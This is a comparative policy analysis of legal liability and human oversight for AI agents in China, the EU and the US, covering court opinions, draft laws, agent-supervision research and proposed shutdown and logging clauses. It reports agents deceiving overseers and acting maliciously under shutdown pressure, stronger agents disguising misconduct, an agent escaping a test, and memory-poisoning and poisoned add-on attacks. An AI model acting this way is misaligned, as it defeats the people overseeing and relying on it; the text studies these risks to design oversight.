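| Fault | The default for AI | Fault, harm and a causal link | By rebutting any of these |
| Presumed fault | Mishandled personal information, under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law | Unlawful handling, harm and a causal link | By proving that it was not at fault |
| No fault | Producers of defective products | A defect, harm and a causal link | By proving a statutory defence, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale |

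If a recruitment agent leaked an applicant's file to other companies, the employer would have to prove that it was not at fault. But if an agent wrongly rejected a supplier's bid and the supplier sued, the supplier would have to prove fault.

Proving a claim is hard when the other side holds the records. Sun Haoliang, a law professor who analyses the opinion in 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), explains that a court may presume a claim is true if the opposing party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it. Courts should also use experts and technical investigators to establish the facts. In the Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), Cheng Zijiao questions whether carmakers will hand over complete accident data. The presumption is also less useful if the company never recorded the data, so the duty to keep logs matters to victims as well as regulators.

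### How autonomy changes the duty of care

To decide whether someone was at fault, judges consider the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, transparency and risks. For developers and providers, they also consider the precautions taken and what was technically possible. For users, they consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

The court doesn't specify whether providers of more autonomous agents must take more care. They probably must, because a user who sees only the finished order can't correct the steps that led to it. Li Jian, who heads one of the court's civil divisions, said at the press conference that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, although Li was talking about copyright.

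Giving an agent more autonomy can also make a person more responsible for the harm it causes. A manager who lets an agent buy supplies unsupervised for a week takes a risk that a more cautious manager avoids. A judge might therefore ask who chose the level of autonomy. The vendor looks more careless than the manager if it shipped the agent with approvals switched off, but less so if the manager switched them off after a clear warning.

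Sun thinks that providers must take more care in fields such as medicine and finance, but victims still have to prove fault. Fang Jianzhong of Hangzhou Dianzi University, in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), says the test for fault is still hard to apply. For example, judges have no set limit on how often a purchasing agent may misread a quantity before its provider is at fault. The planned mandatory standard on agents could help, since a provider whose product did not meet the standard would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

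Article 7 is more precise, but it covers generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. A provider is liable if it doesn't promptly stop generating the content after the victim sends a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, justified this by pointing out that providers can't predict every prompt or check every output. The rule works for a chatbot that keeps repeating a lie, but it is much less useful for an agent that has already sent 80,000 yuan to the wrong account, because the notice would come too late to prevent the payment.

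Providers can't always wait for a notice, though. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), members of the court's judicial committee would not rule out liability for providers that ignored obvious infringement. They relied on Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers internet companies that know, or should know, what their users are doing.

Open-source developers get more protection. Another article in the same newspaper, *以人为本智能向善* (2026), reports that courts may excuse developers who give away code modules and publicly explain their functions and security risks. This could help the makers of agents such as OpenClaw, but the rule is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it may not apply when an agent wipes someone's hard drive.

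### Robots and cars

The court's outline of the opinion lists a rule for AI products and another for cars, but none specifically for robots. Sun places AI products with a physical form under product liability, which should include factory robots. To decide whether a product was defective, courts consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. CMS's *Product Liability and Warranty Litigation in China* states that producers are required by statute to compensate for injury and for damage to property other than the product itself.

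A worker hit by a robot arm would therefore have to prove that the arm was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company harmed by a software agent would usually have to prove carelessness. It is unclear which rule applies when an agent in the cloud controls the arm. The worker would want the arm and the agent treated as one product, while the software company would prefer to call the agent a service.

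Proving a defect can be difficult too. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) describe a Taizhou case about an automatic braking system that couldn't detect certain objects. The user manual warned of this, so the court held that the limitation was not an unreasonable danger and that the system was not defective. An agent's maker could try the same argument if its manual told users to check quantities.

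If a defect in a car with assisted driving and the driver's fault together cause harm, victims can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that each liable party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court can't work out the shares.

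### An unwanted order is mostly a contract problem

Article 3 concerns harm outside contracts, so it doesn't decide whether the company has to pay for the boxes. But a Chinese court has considered whether an AI system's promise binds the company behind it. 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025 and received wrong information about one of its campuses. The chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later admitted the error and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where Liang then sued for 9,999 yuan.

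People's Court Daily notes that the provider was not held liable in China's first "AI hallucination" case. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and can't make a declaration of intent, and that the system's promise was not the provider's declaration either.

The packaging company would probably be less successful with this argument. The chatbot's provider had never chosen to offer compensation through the chatbot, whereas the company gave its agent a budget and had it negotiate. A supplier therefore has good reason to treat the agent's acceptance as the company's. The company could then try to recover its loss from the software vendor, but the vendor's terms may limit compensation to a few months' fees. Under Article 506 of the Civil Code, such a limit is invalid if the vendor caused the property loss deliberately or through gross negligence, but one misread number may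 not meet that standard.

### Help before anyone finds fault

Clause 6.5(e) of the Application Guide encourages organisations to set up unconditional relief in advance for applications that affect people's physical safety. After a major accident, they would pay immediately, on humanitarian grounds and without requiring a reason. TC260 explains that responsibility is difficult to assign because AI is hard to interpret and prone to hallucination. A dispute over who caused an injury can take years, and the victim may need urgent treatment before it is resolved.

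For the worker hit by the robot arm, this could mean money for treatment before anyone knows whether the sensor, the model or a colleague was to blame. It could also reduce the pressure to establish fault quickly. But TC260 doesn't specify the amount, who should contribute when several companies are involved, or whether a payment counts towards later compensation. A company might hesitate to pay if a court could treat the payment as an admission of fault. A standard that made the relief compulsory would have to settle these points, probably through insurance.

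### Three scholars' drafts of an AI law

The default in Article 3 of the court's opinion applies unless a statute provides otherwise, so a national AI law could change liability for agents without any change to the opinion. Three groups of Chinese scholars have written drafts of such a law, none of which has legal force.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its model AI law in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) made it available in English. It centers on a "negative list" of risky AI activities that would need a permit. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published their own draft in March 2024, which places heavier duties on "critical AI".

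The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 has just 13. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law, with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. According to AI Safety in China's summary, Article 26 treats an activity as high-risk if it affects life, safety, major property or fundamental rights, in fields such as employment, finance, healthcare and court decisions. It also covers systems whose capacity for automated decisions could cause systemic risk. The recruitment agent would clearly qualify, and the purchasing agent might if 80,000 yuan counted as "major property".

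The drafts differ in when the state intervenes. A permit system lets officials stop a risky agent before launch, while the Nanjing draft would leave most details of state intervention to later rules. Articles 29 to 36 of the Nanjing draft set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, and Articles 37 to 42 give rights to the people affected. These lists could help victims even if they still had to prove fault, because a breach of a written duty is easier to show than general carelessness. A legislature could go further and presume fault for high-risk agents, as Chinese law already does in personal information cases.

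China may not adopt any of this soon. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified AI law. One said the conditions for it were not yet in place, and the other said a systematic law would be too rigid.

### The EU: new rules for products, old rules for users

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must oversee it, follow the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25. For example, an employer that buys a general office agent and sets it to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

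The Act gives victims no right to compensation, but the revised Product Liability Directive does. It holds makers of defective software liable, even if they were not at fault, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A maker that still controls the product through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered or breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

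The directive treats software more strictly than the Chinese opinion does, but only for some victims. A person whose AI assistant deletes family photos could claim the cost of restoring them. The packaging company could not claim, because only individuals can. A job applicant whose only loss is the job could not claim either.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 covering fault-based claims, including claims against companies that use AI. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against users of AI therefore depend mostly on the law of each member state. The rejected applicant has an advantage because EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer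 once the facts suggest discrimination.

### The US: juries and state law

The United States has no national liability standard for AI, as Zhao notes, and courts apply state law case by case. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the victim usually has to show a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning.

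US courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The question has come up in two suits over the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots, Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI. In Garcia, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. The Fudan University report *我们还是理性人吗？* (2026) presents both suits as turning points in the American debate on AI companions. But when a loss is purely financial, such as from an unwanted order for boxes, many states bar most negligence claims between businesses and leave the businesses to rely on their contract, so the result would be close to the Chinese one.

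Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Chinese opinion has a similar effect because the court treats people and companies as responsible, never the AI.

Liability would be harder to judge when an agent escapes from a test, as in the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody approves each step. A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer designed or supervised the test carelessly. In California, the developer couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense, so leaving humans out of the process would not protect it from liability.

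### Penalties

China's voluntary guides carry no penalties, but an agent's operator can still break a binding law. Article 134 of the Criminal Law punishes people who break safety rules in production or other operations and cause a death or another serious accident. The maximum sentence is three years in prison in ordinary cases and seven in the worst. The article could apply to a technician who caused such an accident by disabling a robot's speed limit. Article 20 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion confirms that people who commit crimes with AI face prosecution. Under the opinion's general principles, judges should treat innovative research with caution.

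Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act sets no fine for the individual recruiter who oversaw the system. In the US, penalties depend mainly on the state. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation by a large developer.

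### Blame on the person who clicked "approve"

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described people who are blamed when automated systems fail as a "moral crumple zone". A human operator may protect the company that designed the system by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's concern fits the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although the safety driver could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. The driver, who had been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also criticised its safety culture and supervision of drivers.

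Suppose an attacker changes the packaging supplier's account number in the agent's memory. The approval request shows the right supplier and the right amount, 80,000 yuan, but no account number, so the manager cannot tell from it that the account has changed. The manager approves the payment, and the attacker gets the money.

**China.** The Supreme People's Court's opinion is fairly favorable to the manager because Article 3 takes into account what a user could foresee and control. If someone outside the company suffers a loss, the employer must pay under Article 1191 of the Civil Code. The employer can recover the money from the manager only if the manager acted intentionally or with gross negligence. However, the vendor could cite the Taizhou braking case and argue that its manual told users to check account numbers, even though the screen didn't show them.

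China Daily (2026) reports that, in a criminal case from February 2026, a driver named Wang used illegal accessories to evade the monitoring of an assisted-driving system and was sentenced to a month and 15 days in detention and fined 4,000 yuan. The top court said drivers "retain full responsibility for safe driving" after switching such a system on. This principle is reasonable for someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard, but it would be unfair to a manager who used the safeguard as intended.

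The EU's Product Liability Directive has the clearest protection, though it doesn't cover the packaging company's loss. If a nurse approves a dose that a defective hospital agent calculated and the patient is injured, the nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the agent's maker owes the patient under Article 13. Recital 31 adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is less favourable to manufacturers than the Taizhou ruling. The maker may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the nurse under national law. In Germany, employees who were only slightly careless generally don't have to compensate their employer.

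California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI but expressly lets it present evidence that other people were at fault. This gives a vendor more reason to blame the manager who approved the agent's action. Employers usually pay for harm that their staff cause at work, and California requires them to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. But most American employers can dismiss the manager without proving any fault.

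In all three systems, much depends on whether the manager can prove what the approval request showed. A log entry reading "approved by office manager, 2:02 p.m." makes the manager look responsible. A saved copy of the request would show that the account number was missing, and the time spent on each approval would show whether the company had left the manager enough time to check. The company and the vendor usually hold this evidence. If the manager is sued in China, the Supreme People's Court's rule on withheld data could force whoever holds the evidence to either produce it or let the judge assume it supports the manager.

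## What Chinese experiments show about supervising agents

The office manager can stop a bad payment only if software recognises that the payment is risky, the agent asks for approval, and the manager can tell a good request from a bad one. The Chinese approval rules assume that all of this happens. Chinese researchers have tested whether agents recognise trouble and ask for help, but they have usually replaced the manager with a prepared answer or another AI model.

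Many of these experiments use agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen, as ByteDance's Doubao assistant does. Because errors accumulate across steps, an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish only about 35 percent of ten-step tasks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Help with one or two hard steps can therefore let it complete many tasks it would otherwise fail.

### How often a phone agent asks, and what it gains

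In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University taught a phone agent to rate its own confidence. They collected 1,000 instructions in English and Chinese for situations where agents often fail, such as vague requests, unexpected interruptions and pop-ups. A small open model attempted the tasks while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each action from 1 to 5. They then trained the small model to predict the score along with the action, and it asks for help when it predicts a score below 4.

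The original model finished 14 percent of the test tasks. After ordinary training on the team's examples, it finished 56 percent without asking for help. OS-Kairos, which can ask for help, finished 88 percent. The rise from 56 to 88 percent is therefore the fairest measure of what asking adds. It is still optimistic, because the test supplied the correct action from an answer key whenever the agent asked, whereas a human supervisor would not always be available or right.

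OS-Kairos finished only 25 percent of the tasks on AITZ, a public benchmark, even though the same kind of answer key gave it the correct answer whenever it asked. The failures must have come from steps where the agent went wrong without asking.

Cheng and colleagues also ran 50 instructions on real phones with a person available to help, and the agent finished 35 of them. When GPT-4o answered the agent's requests instead, the agent finished 16, about as many as GPT-4o managed alone (18). The agent was the same in both runs, so the improvement came from better help. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing human approvers with a second model, although today's models are far better than GPT-4o. The researchers counted finished tasks and steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the helper would have noticed a mistake that the agent never raised.

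The paper's accuracy figures also give a rough idea of how often the agent asks. By its formulas, OS-Kairos asked on more than 70 percent of the steps where it needed help, as judged by GPT-4o's scores, and carried on alone on 96.44 percent of the steps where it didn't. It made the right choice between asking and acting on 86.87 percent of all steps. If *n* is the share of steps that needed help, and the first figure is exactly 70 percent, then:

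0.9644 × (1 − *n*) + 0.70 × *n* = 0.8687

This makes *n* about 0.36. The agent then asks on about 28 percent of its steps (0.70 × 0.36 + 0.0356 × 0.64), or roughly three times over two five-step tasks. A company whose agents took 2,000 such steps a day would receive about 560 requests a day, more than enough to exhaust a reviewer, and the agents would still miss up to three in ten of the steps where they should have asked.

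An agent's confidence is also different from the risk of its action. OS-Kairos asks the user when it has low confidence that it has chosen the right button, whereas AIIA's guide calls for a person to confirm transfers and deletions however confident the agent is. The agent might ask about an unfamiliar search filter, then pay the supplier 80,000 yuan without asking because the "Pay" button is easy to find. A product that used OS-Kairos's method would still need a list of actions that always require approval.

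### Recognising when something is wrong

Several of the same researchers then worked with the phone maker OPPO on an experiment that comes closer to the rules. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60 percent show a situation in which the agent should stop and ask:

- a disruption, such as a pop-up or a lost connection
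- a sensitive action, such as giving an app access to the user's location
- an instruction with missing information
- several reasonable choices

Existing agents put the screenshots in the right group (one of these four, or "normal") 47 to 61 percent of the time. The smaller VeriOS agent reached 80 percent after training. Some of its remaining errors probably do little harm, because an agent that mistakes missing information for a choice between options will still ask a question.

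The researchers also checked whether each agent then took the correct action:

| Situation | Best existing model | Larger VeriOS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasonable choices | 17% | 48% |
| Missing information | 21% | 73% |
| Disruption | 50% | 84% |
| Sensitive action | 78% | 94% |
| Normal screen | 72% | 70% |
| All screenshots | 54% | 74% |

The VeriOS agent improved most where the instruction was incomplete. It still got fewer than half of the steps right when there were several reasonable choices. Such choices are common in purchasing, where a supplier may list the same box in two thicknesses.

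Answers can also confuse an agent that hasn't learned to use them. When the team added correct questions and answers to the instructions of untrained models, one small model's success rate on normal screens fell from 38 to 30 percent, while the largest model's fell by only about one point.

The test is so small that a few different answers would change the results a lot. The percentages for the existing models are consistent with a test set of 187 screenshots, 27 showing sensitive actions and 14 showing missing information. The researchers also wrote the human's answers in advance. Wu and colleagues call their agent only "somewhat trustworthy".

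In ordinary use, risky screens are much rarer than in this collection. Suppose five screens in 100 call for a question, and an agent asks on four of them but also on 10 percent of the other 95. The user would get 13 or 14 questions, only four of them useful.

### Checking an action before it happens

*SeerGuard* (2026) describes a separate model that screens the user's instruction to a phone agent and then predicts the result of each action the agent proposes. In one case study, an agent running on GPT-5.1 continues towards a malicious website because each step looks reasonable by itself, while the predicting model blocks the step beforehand. AIIA's examples of high-risk operations don't cover this danger, since they don't include opening a web page. The case studies show that prediction can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

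*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control, a statistical method for deciding how cautious software should be, to phone agents. In the standard version of the method, engineers first pick a tolerable rate of harmful actions, say 1 percent. They then test the system on *n* examples not used in training and choose a setting whose measured rate is below the limit by a margin of about 1/(*n* + 1). Even a system that makes no mistakes therefore needs 99 examples to support a limit of 1 percent.

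The limit is an average, and it holds only if future tasks resemble the examples. A purchasing agent tested on honest suppliers would not be guaranteed to stay within it when dealing with a fraudulent one. The approach could still suit the drafters of the mandatory standard, because a laboratory can check an agent against a maximum error rate using a published set of tasks.

### Software that helps the supervisor

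The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a set of models that read a record of an agent's actions and diagnose what went wrong. According to AI Safety in China, the diagnosis covers where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. If an agent pays an attacker, for example, the diagnosis might identify a false account number in the agent's memory, a failure to check the number, and a financial loss. A reviewer would then know to correct the memory before restarting the agent, which the label "unsafe" alone would not show.

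The models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and free to download, so a company could run one on its own computers without sending its purchasing records to anyone. The laboratory tested them partly on ATBench, a collection of 500 human-verified agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools. According to the newsletter, AgentDoG diagnosed the causes of failures better than the much larger general models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The laboratory built both the models and ATBench, so results from an outside group would be more convincing.

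ATBench measures whether the software reaches the right diagnosis, but not whether that diagnosis helps a manager make a better decision. A confident but wrong explanation could make a manager less careful. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes the next version, the model judges an agent's entire sequence of actions. That suits an investigation, but an approver needs a warning before the last action, when the sequence is still incomplete.

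*AIR* (2026), from Tianjin University, deals with incidents that have already begun. When AIR detects a problem while the agent is running, it guides the agent to contain the damage and recover using the agent's existing tools, then writes a rule to block similar failures. After the mistaken order for 10,000 boxes, the agent might hold further payments and email the supplier to cancel, and AIR might add a rule that the agent must compare every quantity with the original request.

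The newsletter reports success rates above 90 percent for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing repeats, in tests on coding agents, physical agents and agents that operate computers. If each stage worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed in about 73 percent of incidents (0.9³).

AIR's main weakness as a form of oversight is that the agent carries out its own repair. This is reasonable after an ordinary mistake but risky if an attacker controls the agent. *AIR* acknowledges that the results depend on good rules and on the agent's reasoning, that a bad configuration could protect too little or restrict too much, and that people still need to oversee the system. AIR therefore reduces the supervisor's work in an emergency, but the supervisor still needs a way to stop the agent from outside.

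### Agents under pressure

The tests of OS-Kairos and VeriOS involve agents that fail because they are confused. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do wrong to be useful. Two AI models acted out multi-step dilemmas in which the agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. According to AI Safety in China, eight of the ten models tested had misalignment rates above 65 percent, meaning they usually put the task ahead of ethical limits. The main triggers were the prospect of being shut down and loyalty to a particular client. Some agents also misled the people responsible for them.

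The rate is high partly because the experiment's design meant that an agent that behaved well had to fail its task. The rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave while buying boxes. But it weakens the assumption that agents will ask for approval, because an agent that prioritizes finishing has a reason to avoid a question that might end the task. That strengthens the case for enforcing approval rules with separate software.

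The researchers came from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile. China Mobile is also the lead drafter of the planned mandatory standard, so the drafters should have easy access to these findings.

Better reasoning didn't lower the rates. It shifted the misconduct from deception towards open rule-breaking, which the agent then justified. Open rule-breaking should be easier for a supervisor to spot. However, a Fudan University team found the opposite using AutoControl Arena, a system for building realistic test environments. Weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate work. The two teams used different tests, so it is still unclear whether supervision becomes harder as agents improve.

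Attackers can also make a risky action look routine. In another experiment that the newsletter describes, poisoned add-ons for coding agents succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for a cruder attack. The existing filters caught obviously malicious instructions but not ones that resembled normal work, and a busy human approver would probably have the same trouble.

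### What reached TC260's standards programme

TC260 released a technical report on agents on 31 March 2026, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). The 90-page report is not binding. According to AI Safety in China's summary, TC260 groups the risks by what an agent does (perceive, plan, remember and act) and identifies 11 threats with countermeasures.

Most of the report concerns practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread through connected systems. TC260 also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and mechanisms for intervening, which suggests some concern about losing control. It proposes eight standards and gives six of them priority for the next one to two years. Several of its subjects match work that TC260 was already doing or soon began:

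| Subject in the report | Closest TC260 project | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security framework for agents | "Basic Specification for Agent Security", proposed the same week | Closely, judging by the title |
| Mechanisms for intervening | Human intervention and emergency shutdown in the draft mandatory standard | Closely |
| Security of connections between agents | Draft practice guide on agent interaction, July 2026 | Closely, but a practice guide ranks below a standard |
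| Security classes for agent applications | Draft method for classifying AI applications | Partly, since it covers AI in general |
| Security testing of agents | No specific title on WG9's spring agenda | No clear match |
| Security of several agents working together | No specific title on WG9's spring agenda | No clear match |

The overlap doesn't prove that the report led to the projects. The committee was probably working on the report and the mandatory standard at the same time. WG9 met during the same week, and its agenda already listed a draft with the standard's official English title, "General security requirements for agent applications," so the drafters seem to have had a text almost three months before the project was approved.

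SESEC reports that WG9 discussed eight new project proposals for 2026. These are clearly not the eight agent standards that TC260 proposed in its report, because the agenda's list includes AI-generated content and large models in government.

The lack of a clear match for security testing matters most for oversight, because a company can add a confirmation button, but only a test would show whether its agent displays the button at the right moments. WG9's agenda also has no title about how well people supervise agents.

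### When real people supervise

The strongest Chinese evidence here on real-time human help is the 50-task phone test of OS-Kairos, in which a person answered when the agent asked. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States tested CowPilot, a browser tool that instead lets users watch a web agent, pause it and take over. In case studies on five common websites, people and the agent together finished 95 percent of the tasks, and people performed about 15 percent of the steps.

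CowPilot's 95 percent doesn't show that it is better than OS-Kairos, at 70 percent, because the tasks and models were different. Comparing who starts the intervention is more useful. CowPilot's users decide when to step in, so they can correct mistakes the agent doesn't detect, but they have to keep watching. OS-Kairos lets its user do something else until it requests help, but the user may never hear about mistakes it fails to flag. A purchasing system could combine the two by asking the manager before every payment and letting them interrupt at any time.

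Watching an agent may not be enough to supervise it. *Plover* (2026) reports a study in which six people used an early prototype of a tool for steering agents. Most struggled to judge whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated actions that changed little on the screen. The study shows designers that this problem exists, but it is too small to show how common it is.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is more relevant to the dangers that approval rules address. It examines how people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden charges or buttons that make refusal difficult. Human oversight helped avoid more of these tricks, but supervising took mental effort and narrowed people's attention. Someone concentrating on the agent's next click may overlook a charge elsewhere on the page.

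Researchers planning a similar trial in China could borrow measures from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which analyses when and how much real users intervene. Suppose a purchase takes 20 steps and the manager takes over twice, performing four of the steps. The frequency of intervention is 2 interventions ÷ 20 steps, or 0.1, and the intensity is 4 human steps ÷ 16 agent steps, or 0.25. The study also records how far into the task people step in and whether they hand control back. If managers mostly intervene after the payment, the approval step comes too late.

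These measures describe what supervisors do, but a trial of approval rules would also have to count the bad actions that supervisors miss. Researchers could give office staff a realistic stream of requests, hide some bad ones among them, and randomly assign people to different approval screens. One group might see only a confirmation message, and another the full payment details.

Such a trial would need about 120 bad requests per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 70 to 85 percent in the share of bad requests caught, even if every decision were independent. If one request in 100 is bad, as it might be in a well-run company, each group would need 12,000 requests, which would take 400 hours at two minutes each. Researchers could save time by making half of the requests bad, but the miss rate would then probably be misleadingly low, as in Wolfe's search experiment.

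## Which oversight norms China, the EU and the US could share

Suppose a software company sells the same recruitment agent to employers in Shenzhen, Hamburg and Chicago. It wants to test once whether people can supervise the agent, then use the results in all three places. This requires an interoperable norm, meaning a requirement that one product or procedure can satisfy under several legal systems.

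China, the EU and the US could share an oversight norm under different laws, as long as the norm means the same thing in all three. For example, a Chinese mandatory standard, a European technical standard and an American purchasing contract could all require an agent to halt within two seconds, each with its own penalty.

### Eight controls side by side

The judgements in this table concern what the texts ask for, not how binding they are. The US entries include voluntary guidance.

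| Control | Do the three ask for the same thing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-risk acts | China and the US do; the EU has almost no counterpart | AIIA and the allied cyber agencies want a pause before risky actions, but the AI Act requires one only for biometric matches |
| Limits on authority | China and the US do; the AI Act has no direct counterpart | Both want an agent to have only the permissions its task needs |
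| Takeover | Similar words, different things | TC260 means that a person takes on the running task; the EU and US texts let a person intervene, but nobody has to finish the job |
| Shutdown | Yes | All three want a person to be able to halt a system that is going wrong |
| Rollback | Similar words, different things | TC260 means an earlier software version, the EU's "reverse" concerns an output, and the US texts on AI set no specific duty |
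| Identity | Similar words, different things; no EU counterpart for individual agents | China plans registered codes, while NIST wants to build on companies' existing login systems |
| Logs | Yes, in outline | All three want a record of what happened, when and with what result |
| Named responsible person | Similar words, different things | TC260 wants one person to answer for safety, the EU wants competent overseers, and NIST wants documented roles |

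Similar wording can mislead a company more than an obvious gap does. A Chinese laboratory might certify that the recruitment agent supports rollback because the provider can restore last month's version. A German inspector checking compliance with Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act would want to know whether the recruiter can withdraw 300 rejections, which the certificate doesn't show.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is more optimistic than the table about agreement on limits to an agent's authority. It describes "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, as one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, but the rules it cites come from Singapore, the US and China, not the EU. The nearest EU rule is probably in the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require many software products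 to protect against unauthorised access from 11 December 2027. That could cover even a purchasing agent, but it doesn't specifically require a company to limit an agent's access to what its current task needs.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions falls just short of being a norm that China, the EU and the US could share. Companies already build approval into their products. Casper and Mindermann describe how OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user before actions with real-world consequences, and how the LangChain toolkit lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call. The Singapore government's framework for agents also has a good list of triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user sets. That list would cover an email ordering 10,000 boxes, which a list of technical operations could miss.

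The EU is the obstacle to a shared norm of approval before an action. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on review afterwards, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate section on approval before an action except for biometric identification, although an alert could presumably put an action on hold.

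Shutdown and logs are therefore the best candidates for shared norms. There is also some evidence that a reliable way to stop an agent becomes more useful as people get used to agents. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

### A shared requirement for stopping

A common clause on shutdown could read like this:

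1. A person whom the operator has authorised can halt the agent at any time, through a control that the agent cannot change, delay or switch off.
2. After the halt, the agent starts no new action and no other agent, and separate software withdraws its access to outside systems.
3. The provider states how long a halt takes and describes the safe state in which the system ends up.
4. The person can see which actions finished, which never started and which are still uncertain.

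The condition in the first point, that the agent can't interfere with the control, already has support in several countries. Casper and Mindermann report that Singapore's regulator wants kill switches to run on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. Huawei forbids agents on HarmonyOS from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program. OpenAI has argued that agents should not be able to stop a user from shutting them down. The other three points go further than most existing texts. The fourth would have prevented the office manager's double payment to the supplier.

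The provider would show a test report as evidence. A laboratory would give the agent realistic tasks, tell it to finish them no matter what, and halt it at random moments, including halfway through a payment or a batch of rejection emails. It would measure the time from the halt to the agent's last outgoing message. A day later, it would check for scheduled payments, passwords that still work and other agents still running.

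This test needs no human volunteers, so a laboratory could run it thousands of times. By the rule of thumb used for breakout tests, 3,000 halts without a failure would be evidence of a failure rate below about 0.1 percent (3 ÷ 3,000). The result would apply only to the version tested, so the provider would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the software around it.

### A shared requirement for logs

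For logs, the clause could read:

1. Whenever the agent sends, pays, signs, deletes or changes something outside itself, software that the agent cannot edit records it automatically.
2. The entry gives the time, the agent, the person or organisation behind the task, the permission the agent relied on, the action and the result.
3. If a person approved the action, the entry also shows who it was, what the request displayed and how long the decision took.
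4. An inspector can detect any later change to the log.
5. The company keeps the log for six months, or longer where the law requires it.

The third point would protect an approver whose screen never showed the attacker's account number. The saved screens would also contain more personal data than most logs do, so a company might store them separately and let fewer people see them.

A laboratory could test how much people can learn from the log, whereas an ordinary compliance checklist could only confirm that the log exists. The laboratory would run 100 tasks and keep its own record of what happened. It would then give only the log to an examiner who hadn't seen the tasks, ask who authorised each action and what the outcome was, and check the answers against its own record. It would also alter a few log entries to see whether the company's tools detected the changes.

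The two clauses would meet, or help to meet, these provisions:

| | Stopping | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| China | Application Guide, 6.1(g) and 6.5(d), both draft and voluntary; "emergency shutdown" in the draft mandatory standard | The Cybersecurity Law's rule on network logs; clause 7 of the Agent Opinions; "log retention" in the draft mandatory standard |
| EU | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Act, Article 12, and the storage periods in Articles 19 and 26(6) |
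| US | NIST's MANAGE 2.4, voluntary; the fail-safe in M-25-21, for high-impact federal uses | AU-3 and AU-12 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, for federal systems |

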